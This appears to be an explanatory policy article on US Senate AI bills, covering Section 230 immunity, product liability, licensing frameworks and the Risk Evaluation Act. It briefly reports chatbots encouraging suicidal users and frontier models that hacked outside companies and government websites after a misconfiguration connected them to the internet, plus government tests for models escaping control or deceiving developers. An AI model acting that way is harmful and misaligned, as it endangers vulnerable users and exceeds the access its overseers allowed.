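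The bill would have removed AI companies' Section 230 defence, but it neither required them to test their models nor set a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a company. The announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, said the bill would also "empower" people harmed by generative AI to sue in federal or state court. But the bill did not create a private right of action, which Hawley had asked for in May, so it would have helped only people who already had a claim under another law.

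### Two examples

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the answer includes a made-up conviction for theft. The applicant can sue the AI company for defamation under state law. She has to show that the statement was false, that somebody else read it, that the company was at fault and, usually, that it harmed her. Fault is difficult to show because no employee of the company wrote the statement or saw it before the employer did. She would have a better case if she had already complained about the same false statement and the company had ignored her.

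Without the bill, an AI company that is sued can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start under Section 230. If the judge agrees, the case ends, often before the company has had to hand over any documents. If not, the plaintiff still has to prove her claims. The bill would remove the Section 230 defense without changing the plaintiff's burden of proof.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to kill himself, and he does. His parents can sue for wrongful death. They might argue that the company was negligent, or that the chatbot was a defective product with an unsafe design and no adequate warning. The company can reply that software is not a product, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, or that the chatbot did not cause the death. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's independent act, which makes causation hard to prove. The bill would not have affected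 any of these defences.

*The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, an article on the technology policy blog Techdirt, criticized Hawley's examples. Hawley had described a Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife, and Techdirt asked what the journalist could possibly sue for. Hawley also cited a man who killed himself after a chatbot asked why he had not done it sooner. Techdirt called it "a huge leap" to hold the chatbot responsible for his death.

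The first criticism is right, since bad marital advice is not illegal. The second is a weaker reason to keep the immunity. A company that knows its chatbot encourages suicidal users is much more blameworthy than one surprised by a single conversation, and a court can tell them apart only if it hears the evidence.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

The immunity covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. An AI company plays a large part in creating what its chatbot writes.

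Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Commerce Committee in March 2026 that the user supplies a prompt, but the company chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and decides how it will run. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, concluded that the company is therefore responsible "in significant measure" for the output and that Section 230 immunity does not apply. He accepted that Section 230 may protect a website that merely hosts content a user made with AI.

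*Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes the opposite assumption, that generative AI already has these protections. It warns that the bill would eliminate them and could stop "the next digital revolution" before it starts. A company defending that position could argue that its model draws on text other people wrote to answer a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites.

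The comparison with search works for some answers. If a chatbot accurately quotes a newspaper article that turns out to be defamatory, the false statement came from the newspaper. But if the chatbot invents a theft conviction, nobody else made the statement, so the company has a much weaker claim to immunity. Carson's reading of the text is better for invented answers, though many answers mix quotation, summary and invention.

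Carson still wanted Congress to settle the matter, because courts had broadened Section 230 before. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applied even when a service knew about specific harmful content and left it up. Carson said later rulings extended the immunity to product design and to the algorithms that promote posts. He feared that judges under pressure to decide new cases quickly would extend it to AI too.

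If Carson is right about the current law, the bill would have spared plaintiffs an expensive preliminary fight over immunity but otherwise changed little for most chatbots. Its effect would have been much smaller than either Hawley or R Street suggested.

### Ordinary products with AI features

The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. This describes ChatGPT, but also email tools that finish sentences and the summaries at the top of search results. The definition has no threshold for size, capability or number of users, so the bill would have applied to small companies as well, unlike a licence for frontier models.

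The word "involves" made the bill even broader. If a user wrote a false accusation on a social network and corrected the grammar with the network's AI writing tool, a plaintiff could argue that the network's conduct involved the use of generative AI and that the network had therefore lost its immunity. Techdirt objected that services using AI would face "long and expensive litigation" over other people's speech. Even a service that expected to win might remove the tool or delete more posts to avoid the cost.

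A broad group of organisations opposed the bill. In a letter to the Senate's leaders dated 11 December 2023, they wrote that it would "threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation" (R Street Institute, 2023). The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

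The bill's defenders replied that a plaintiff must connect the AI to the conduct in the lawsuit, so a social network with an AI writing tool would keep its immunity for posts written without the tool. They also argued that losing immunity does not make a company liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove a case. Hawley made the second argument, telling the Senate that he did not want technology companies "more liable than other American companies".

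These replies address the more alarming predictions but not the problem of the grammar tool. The sponsors could have fixed that problem by removing immunity only where the AI itself produced the harmful part of the content. That version would still have covered both the invented conviction and the advice to a suicidal teenager.

### The request for unanimous consent

The bill went to the Commerce Committee on 14 June 2023, and the legislative tracker LegiScan's record, *US SB1993* (2023), shows no later action. Section 230 is part of communications law, so Hawley and Blumenthal's committee, Judiciary, did not control the bill. On 13 December, Hawley asked the Senate to take the bill from Commerce and pass it immediately by unanimous consent.

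Hawley's speech is in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), the transcript of a day the Senate spent mostly on defence policy. He said that parents could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder but not one whose chatbot told their child to commit suicide, and he blamed Section 230. He said he had also asked every company witness who testified to the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and that all of them had said no. If they were right, Section 230 was not preventing those parents from suing. Hawley's best argument was that Congress should hold the companies to their answer in case their lawyers later argued otherwise.

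Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He first argued that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or held a markup. He contrasted it with a 2017 bill that removed immunity from websites profiting from sex trafficking. The 2017 bill had 70 Senate co-sponsors and was debated extensively in committee before it passed with two votes against.

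Cruz also objected to the substance of the bill. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but feared that repealing large parts of it would lead to more censorship, and he preferred to withdraw immunity from companies that suppressed lawful speech. He also wanted to protect the American lead in AI, and said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times the investment in Chinese ones.

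Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once favoured letting people sue technology companies instead of trying to micromanage them, and asked why AI was different. Cruz said he was still open to using liability in a "focused and targeted way", but did not think it prudent to let trial lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company for AI".

Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023) reported that Cruz was the only senator to object on the floor. The other 99 did not need to object once he had, so their silence does not show that they supported the bill. The bill stayed in the Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

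### Chatbot lawsuits

People sued AI companies anyway, and Section 230 was less of an obstacle in the early cases than Hawley had suggested. In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. OpenAI won without relying on Section 230, so Hawley's bill would not have helped Walters.

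That same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's companion chatbots. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court would rule on those questions in her case.

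The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and included Section 230 among its defences. Its use of that defence gives some support to Hawley's wish to put the companies' earlier assurances into law.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Durbin and Hawley introduced another bill. Unlike the 2023 bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring cases. Because the bill was mainly about lawsuits, it went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sat.

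A developer would be liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care in designing the system, giving inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken every possible care. In most design cases, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

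The parents of the 15-year-old might try to show that the company could have made the chatbot stop the conversation and direct him to a crisis line. The company could not easily argue that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. It also could not rely on terms of service that waive users' right to sue.

The 2023 hearings left open whether government approval should protect a company in court. Under the AI LEAD Act, a judge could consider compliance with safety rules, but compliance would not rule out a finding that the product was defective. Breaking an applicable safety rule would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed.

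The AI LEAD Act would create new claims against AI companies but does not mention Section 230, so a company could still argue that the immunity blocks them. The 2023 bill would have removed that defence but created no new claims, so a plaintiff would be safest with both provisions.

The Durbin-Hawley bill's definition of AI is even broader than the one critics attacked in 2023, and covers most software that makes predictions or recommendations. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the plaintiff sued afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* answered the general objection that AI needs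 different treatment by pointing out that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker's page, lists the bill as introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

By then senators were also considering other forms of liability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 30 September Hawley held a hearing about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. His call at the hearing for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham's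 *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The bill provides for both criminal and civil liability.

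## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. It combined the agency and licences that most of their witnesses had asked for with the lawsuits that Hawley had wanted from the start. The full text, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is about 500 words long. In its announcement, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) called the framework's principles "a solid starting point". A few days later, Blumenthal told colleagues that he and Hawley had no pride of authorship and wanted criticism.

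### The five pillars

An independent oversight body would run the licensing regime. Two kinds of company would have to register with it: developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and developers of models for high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example. To get a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain four programmes:

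- risk management, which normally means looking for ways a model could cause harm and reducing them;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, or rules for how the company collects, stores and uses data;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies "seeking licenses". Read literally, this covers only applicants, though the senators probably also meant companies that already have a licence. The body would work with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general, an office both Blumenthal and Hawley had held, enforce the same rules. The body would also report on how AI was developing and its effects on the economy, including employment. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" of people moving between an agency and the industry it oversees. These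 rules were a response to Hawley's main objection in May, but the senators did not specify any, such as a waiting period before an official could join an AI company.

The framework would let both the oversight body and individuals bring cases against AI companies whose models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable" harm, meaning harm that a court accepts as grounds for a claim. Congress would create new claims where existing law fell short and would make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI. Congress would also directly prohibit non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. The senators did not choose between negligence and strict liability, or settle whether a licence would help a company defend itself in court.

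The national security pillar called for export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on sending advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations.

The framework's transparency provisions would require developers to give users and business customers information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

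The last pillar concerned consumers and children. A company using AI for consequential decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. The framework called these protections "safety brakes". People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and Congress would set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

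Only part of the licensing pillar dealt specifically with frontier models. The rest of the framework would have covered makers of small image generators, companies that screen job applicants and many other ordinary businesses. That gave senators with very different concerns a reason to support it, but it also meant drafting several difficult laws at once.

### A company about to train a GPT-4-class model

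Suppose Congress had enacted the framework word for word, and in late 2023 a company was preparing to train a model about as capable as GPT-4. The company would have to register, describe its model to the oversight body and show that it had the four programmes in place. The body could audit the company during the application. By release, the company would have to publish the required information about the model, arrange access for researchers and find a way to label deepfakes. After release, it would have to report serious incidents, and people harmed by the model could sue.

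The framework's only guide to what counts as "sophisticated" is GPT-4, so the developer of a slightly weaker model, or of a much smaller one that was just as good at chemistry, could not tell whether it needed a licence. In the high-risk category, the framework puts the duty to register on developers, but the developer of a general image-recognition model may not know that a customer has used it to build a facial recognition system.

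The framework is also unclear about when a company would need its licence. The requirement applies to companies "developing" models, which suggests they would need one before training. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) likewise described a plan to restrict work on such models to licensed companies. But a company cannot test a model before training it, so at that stage it could only promise to run the tests. The oversight body could review test results before each release if every model needed its own licence, whereas a single licence for the whole company might cover years of increasingly powerful models.

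A company could honestly run the testing programme that the licence requires and find that its model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. The framework has no rule on whether the licensing body could refuse a licence because of that result. It also does not mention withdrawing a licence, the power that had interested Lindsey Graham most in May. Without some standard for refusal, the licence would certify that a company had tested its model, whatever the tests had found.

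Blumenthal and Hawley's framework did not mention open models, whose weights, or trained parameters, are published. Its export limits might have covered them unintentionally, because people in China can download whatever an American company publishes. A strict reading would ban companies from publishing any advanced model, while a looser one would allow publication but still bar companies from selling Chinese customers a model they could download for free.

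### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after publishing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley discussed it at a hearing with three witnesses: Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, whose chips most AI developers use; and Woodrow Hartzog, who taught law at Boston University. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript lists seven senators as present.

Smith endorsed the main idea with few qualifications. He asked for licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency with real powers. He said a licence was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but would not deal with every problem. He did not want an AI agency to take over drug approval from the FDA, for example, so the FDA and other regulators would need to learn how to assess AI themselves. He also wanted an emergency stop, like a circuit breaker, on any AI that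 controlled an electrical grid or a water supply. He called this a safety brake, a phrase the framework used for notices and human review.

Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, asked Smith whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it. Smith said the licence would mostly be for deploying the model, but that the developer might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared the system to aircraft certification, in which Boeing must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that a new plane is safe before United Airlines can fly it.

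Under Smith's version, the company in the example could train its GPT-4-class model without permission but could not release it until somebody had certified it as safe. This version is clearer than the framework and gives the government grounds for refusal. It is also narrower than WIRED's reading, because a company could build a dangerous model and use it internally without a licence.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in licensing because it was OpenAI's biggest backer and could easily afford to comply. Hawley tested its support by asking Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was 13. He reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and said he did not want children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day, and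 that an eighth-grader could use such a tool to learn algebra. He would not commit to a new age limit, which would have lost Microsoft users at once, whereas supporting a future licence required little of the company. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

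Dally accepted that high-risk uses might need licences, but he dismissed the fear behind much of the July hearing, saying that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI model is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and that it cannot do harm unless somebody connects that output to something harmful. He therefore wanted a human between the two in any critical application.

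The advice is sensible, but it assumes that people will know what they have connected. Roll Call reported that by September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside companies and government websites. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that in four of these cases, it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The cases show that a model can cause real damage without anyone having decided to give it that power, though none amounts to the unstoppable general intelligence that Dally had called fiction.

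He also told the senators that no country, and certainly no company, "controls a chokepoint to AI development". If American firms could not sell chips abroad, he said, customers would buy them elsewhere, perhaps from Singapore, programmers would start writing their software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead. His argument conflicted with both the export limits in the framework and Altman's suggestion in May that scarce chips gave the United States leverage.

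NVIDIA had an interest in selling chips, and Dally conceded that American ones might be the most efficient and the easiest to use. An export limit can be worthwhile even if it only makes a rival's progress slower and more expensive. Dally's point about software is stronger, because a customer who has rebuilt everything around another company's chips may never come back. Smith thought the United States led in chips, cloud computing and foundation models, and he suggested exporting all three together. Under his plan, NVIDIA could sell chips to a country that raised some concerns if they went into a trusted company's data centre, and that company would have to check who its customers were. Blumenthal liked such checks, because a foreign military that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them through a cloud service.

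Hartzog thought lawmakers risked settling for "half measures", which he defined as necessary steps that leave a harmful business model intact. His examples were transparency, reducing bias, and ethical principles. He argued that a perfectly transparent system can still be abusive, and that making facial recognition work equally well on everyone makes it a better surveillance tool. He also said companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises.

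Hartzog praised the framework for using many different tools, but his criticism applies to its central proposal, licensing. All four conditions for a licence are procedures that a company must maintain, so a company could meet them all and still sell a product that he thought nobody should sell. He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people whose data they use. He also wanted it to ban some practices altogether, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed facial recognition, which Hartzog told the hearing could never be safe.

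Mazie Hirono was unsure what a comprehensive measure would look like for a technology that people can use for anything. Bans work best for practices that legislators can name in advance, such as scoring citizens, and less well for general-purpose models whose most dangerous abilities may be unknown even to their developers. Testing and licences are hard to replace for such models.

John Kennedy was the most discouraging of the senators. He said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected it to take small steps. He recommended his own short bill with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, which would give people the right to know when AI had generated something and who owned the AI.

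### The argument over licensing

In a July white paper, Anderljung and colleagues had argued for regulating frontier models before release. They gave three reasons why such models are difficult to control. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers find it hard to keep a released model from causing harm, because users keep discovering ways around the safeguards. And finished models can spread quickly, through theft or publication. Together, these problems make it risky to wait for harm and punish it afterwards. A licence lets the government act before then, while only a few companies have the model and officials know who they are.

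The oldest objection is that licences protect incumbents. Smith raised it himself, telling Ossoff that a licence should not be "so hard that only a small number of big companies can get it". Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without large barriers. Altman's answer in May was to exempt less capable models, but that would not help developers in the framework's high-risk category. A three-person start-up making facial recognition software would have needed a licence however small its model was. Conflict-of-interest rules would not have helped it either, because they restrain an agency's staff and do not reduce the cost of applying.

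Open models are harder to oversee. Dally observed that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive. Ossoff asked how anyone could control a model loaded onto a computer that was then taken offline, and Hartzog answered that monitoring the whole chain would take unprecedented surveillance. Smith imagined an academic building an open model that does only four things well, compared with GPT-4's ten thousand, but one of the four is helping to create a new virus. That model would need little computing power and might never come near a licensing threshold.

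Dally concluded that governments should regulate the use of models rather than their creation, because developers would move abroad if the rules were too strict. But his example of a model carried on a USB drive supports regulating creation. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, which is difficult to hide, while running a stolen or published copy is much easier to conceal. If models are as portable as he said, the last good opportunity to check one is before its developer releases it.

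A licence would still not have stopped Smith's academic. Smith proposed building safety controls into data centres, which would cover open models running there but not those on a private computer. The best reply to the objection is that a check on the largest models could at least give governments some warning. Dangerous abilities will often appear first in these models, which a few companies build, and later in smaller ones as methods improve. Governments could use the time in between to prepare vaccines or repair software. How much this would help depends on how long cheap copies take to become common.

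The third dispute was over definitions. Ossoff told the witnesses that legislation would have to state "in words" what it covered, and asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level. Smith called this a critical question that people in industry, government and universities were still working on. Dally favored deciding by application, with oversight for a model that chooses a medical procedure but not for one that controls a building's temperature. The objection Hirono had made to Montgomery in May applies to this approach, because GPT-4 could do both jobs.

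The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, had told a House committee in June that Congress might need a new agency to license AI software. But in its response to the framework, CSET said that the government first had to define safety, responsibility and harm, so that companies would know what they had to prevent. It suggested starting from a public database of past AI incidents.

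The comparison with aircraft is weakest here. Smith noted that the international system for civil aviation dates from the 1940s, and inspectors today can draw on decades of crashes and standards. Nobody in 2023 knew as much about frontier models, and past incidents cannot show what a more capable model will do. Supporters of licensing could reply that an agency has to begin somewhere, and that it could first collect information and run tests, then set standards for refusing a licence once it knew enough. Blumenthal and Hawley took roughly this approach two years later.

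### The missed deadline

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. He repeated this hope at the September hearing. But he and Hawley did not introduce a bill to create their licensing regime before the Congress ended in January 2025.

Blumenthal and Hawley probably released a framework rather than a bill because they had not yet agreed with anyone on the hardest parts of the text. With less than four months left in the year, even a strongly supportive witness had no definition of the models that would need a licence. Legislative lawyers could draft the language, but the sponsors had to choose the threshold, the grounds for refusing a licence and the treatment of open models. Blumenthal closed the hearing by promising more hearings and asking the public for advice on where to draw the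 line on exports, which suggests that he was still gathering ideas.

The sponsors also had less reason to rush a single large bill than the deadline suggested, because much of the framework could proceed in pieces. The Section 230 bill was already before the Senate, and on the day of the hearing Hawley joined Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Both bills were far easier to write than a licensing law, which would probably also have gone to the Commerce Committee, outside the sponsors' control. This explanation is an inference from the state of the proposal and the Senate's rules, since the hearing took place before the deadline and neither sponsor explained the delay there.

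### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The pair eventually introduced a bill about frontier models on 29 September 2025, when, according to FedScoop, President Trump was turning away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. The department has experience of classified technical work because it runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

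The bill defines an advanced system as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. The bill would therefore probably not have covered GPT-4, the only model the framework named.

A company planning a model above the threshold would become a "covered" developer as soon as it took steps to start the training run. It would have to take part in the testing programme and, on request, give the department the model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Government testers would try to break the model's safeguards with at least the skill of a sophisticated attacker, and would look for signs that it might escape control, deceive its developers or help a foreign adversary. They would then give the company a formal report. A company that refused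 to cooperate, or released a model without cooperating, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Under the Act, a company must take part in testing and supply information before it can release a model. Once it has done both, it can release the model regardless of the report's findings, even if the model failed every test. The government cannot forbid a release on safety grounds, so the Act creates neither a licensing scheme nor a full pre-deployment review.

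The department might still gain some of that power in practice. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the tests, and it is unclear whether a company that released its model halfway through them would have "participated". Officials could delay a release by asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about industrial security rules, described the bill as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one, though it provides no new funding. That is plausible, since few companies would want to release a model despite an unfavorable government report that might later be cited in a lawsuit. Without extra money, however, the department might struggle to test every model on time.

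| | Framework, 2023 | Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4; models for high-risk uses | Systems above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Overseer | New independent body | Department of Energy |
| Condition for release | A licence, though the timing is unclear | Taking part in tests and supplying information |
| Refusal because of test results | Not addressed | No such power |
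| Open models | Not addressed | Publishing one counts as deployment |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | No |
| Section 230, export limits, watermarks, protection of children | Yes | No |
| Duration | Not addressed | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The Act settles most of the questions that the framework left open, usually by requiring less. The sponsors kept government access to frontier models before release. They also kept the concern with jobs, by counting a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets as an adverse incident. They kept independent evaluation too, but much of it would be classified, so they dropped the public database. They also dropped the conflict-of-interest rules. Hawley pursued liability separately, in the AI LEAD Act and other bills.

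In 2023 the senators had asked for a regulator whose standards would be set later, but their 2025 bill would first gather evidence and study licensing. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and could propose a new agency. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for responding if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

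Testing systems before deciding whether to license them makes some of the bill's loose drafting less dangerous. The bill defines a loss of control to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when the user asked for three. In a testing programme, this broad definition only produces some useless data. The definition would be a serious defect if Congress later made such behaviour a ground for refusing a licence.

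The fixed threshold is a bigger weakness. The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. If training efficiency kept growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Bengio and colleagues estimated, then by the end of the programme's seven years, training a model of the same ability would take about 610 times less computing power (2.5⁷ ≈ 610), or some 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The threshold would still catch the largest models, but many models as capable as those that worried the sponsors in 2025 could fall far below it.

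The Act could also cover some small companies. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use counts as a covered developer. A start-up that adapted a published model could have to give the Energy Department its code and data, even though another company had paid for the original training.

In a post titled *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent human extinction from AI, noted a handful of small issues with the bill but welcomed it as a foundation for governing AI.

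The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair was now Ted Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, became a co-sponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

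The hacking incidents of 2026 gave the sponsors a new argument. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). They said the incidents had removed any lingering doubt that AI agents could "wreak havoc" on computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley presented the bill as a modest step. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

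Senate leaders did not take up the Risk Evaluation Act. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a different AI bill with Klobuchar, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI proposal to be ready for a vote before the November elections. Other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, a power that Blumenthal and Hawley had left out of their bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the Risk Evaluation Act at Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

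## The Romney group's framework and bill of 2024

Seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, four other senators proposed a much narrower one. They were Mitt Romney; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee; and Angus King, a Maine independent who sat with the Democrats. King also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel on cyber defence, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). On 16 April 2024 the four sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, who were majority leader Charles Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

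Their covering letter mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, but the framework dealt only with the help an AI model might give to someone making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It did not provide for private lawsuits, set rules on deepfakes or children, or change Section 230. This gave senators who disliked those parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley programme less to object to, but those who cared mainly about elections or jobs had little reason to support the framework.

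The letter called for a "permanent framework" that could also serve as a basis for international coordination, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer's AI working group* (2024). The only federal rules on frontier models at the time came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which any later president could revoke.

### Hardware, development and deployment

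The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the compute threshold from the executive order and wanted the government to re-examine it regularly. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed", so no company would have had to change a product already on sale.

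Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report large purchases to an oversight body. A developer would notify that body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. Before releasing the model, the developer would need to have it evaluated and obtain a licence.

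Licences would be tiered. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or a limited public. Blumenthal and Hawley had not addressed the problem that a model may be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish. Tiers help because a regulator that can only grant or refuse a licence has to treat both kinds of release alike.

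The senators did not settle who would do the licensing. They listed four options:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, working through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls;
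- the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience of classified work;
- a new agency.

An interagency body could draw on weapons experts from across the government, but the departments would have to agree. The Department of Commerce already dealt with chip exporters and AI companies, but because it also promotes American business, it might hesitate to block an American product. The Department of Energy knew the most about nuclear weapons, and Blumenthal and Hawley chose it for their 2025 bill.

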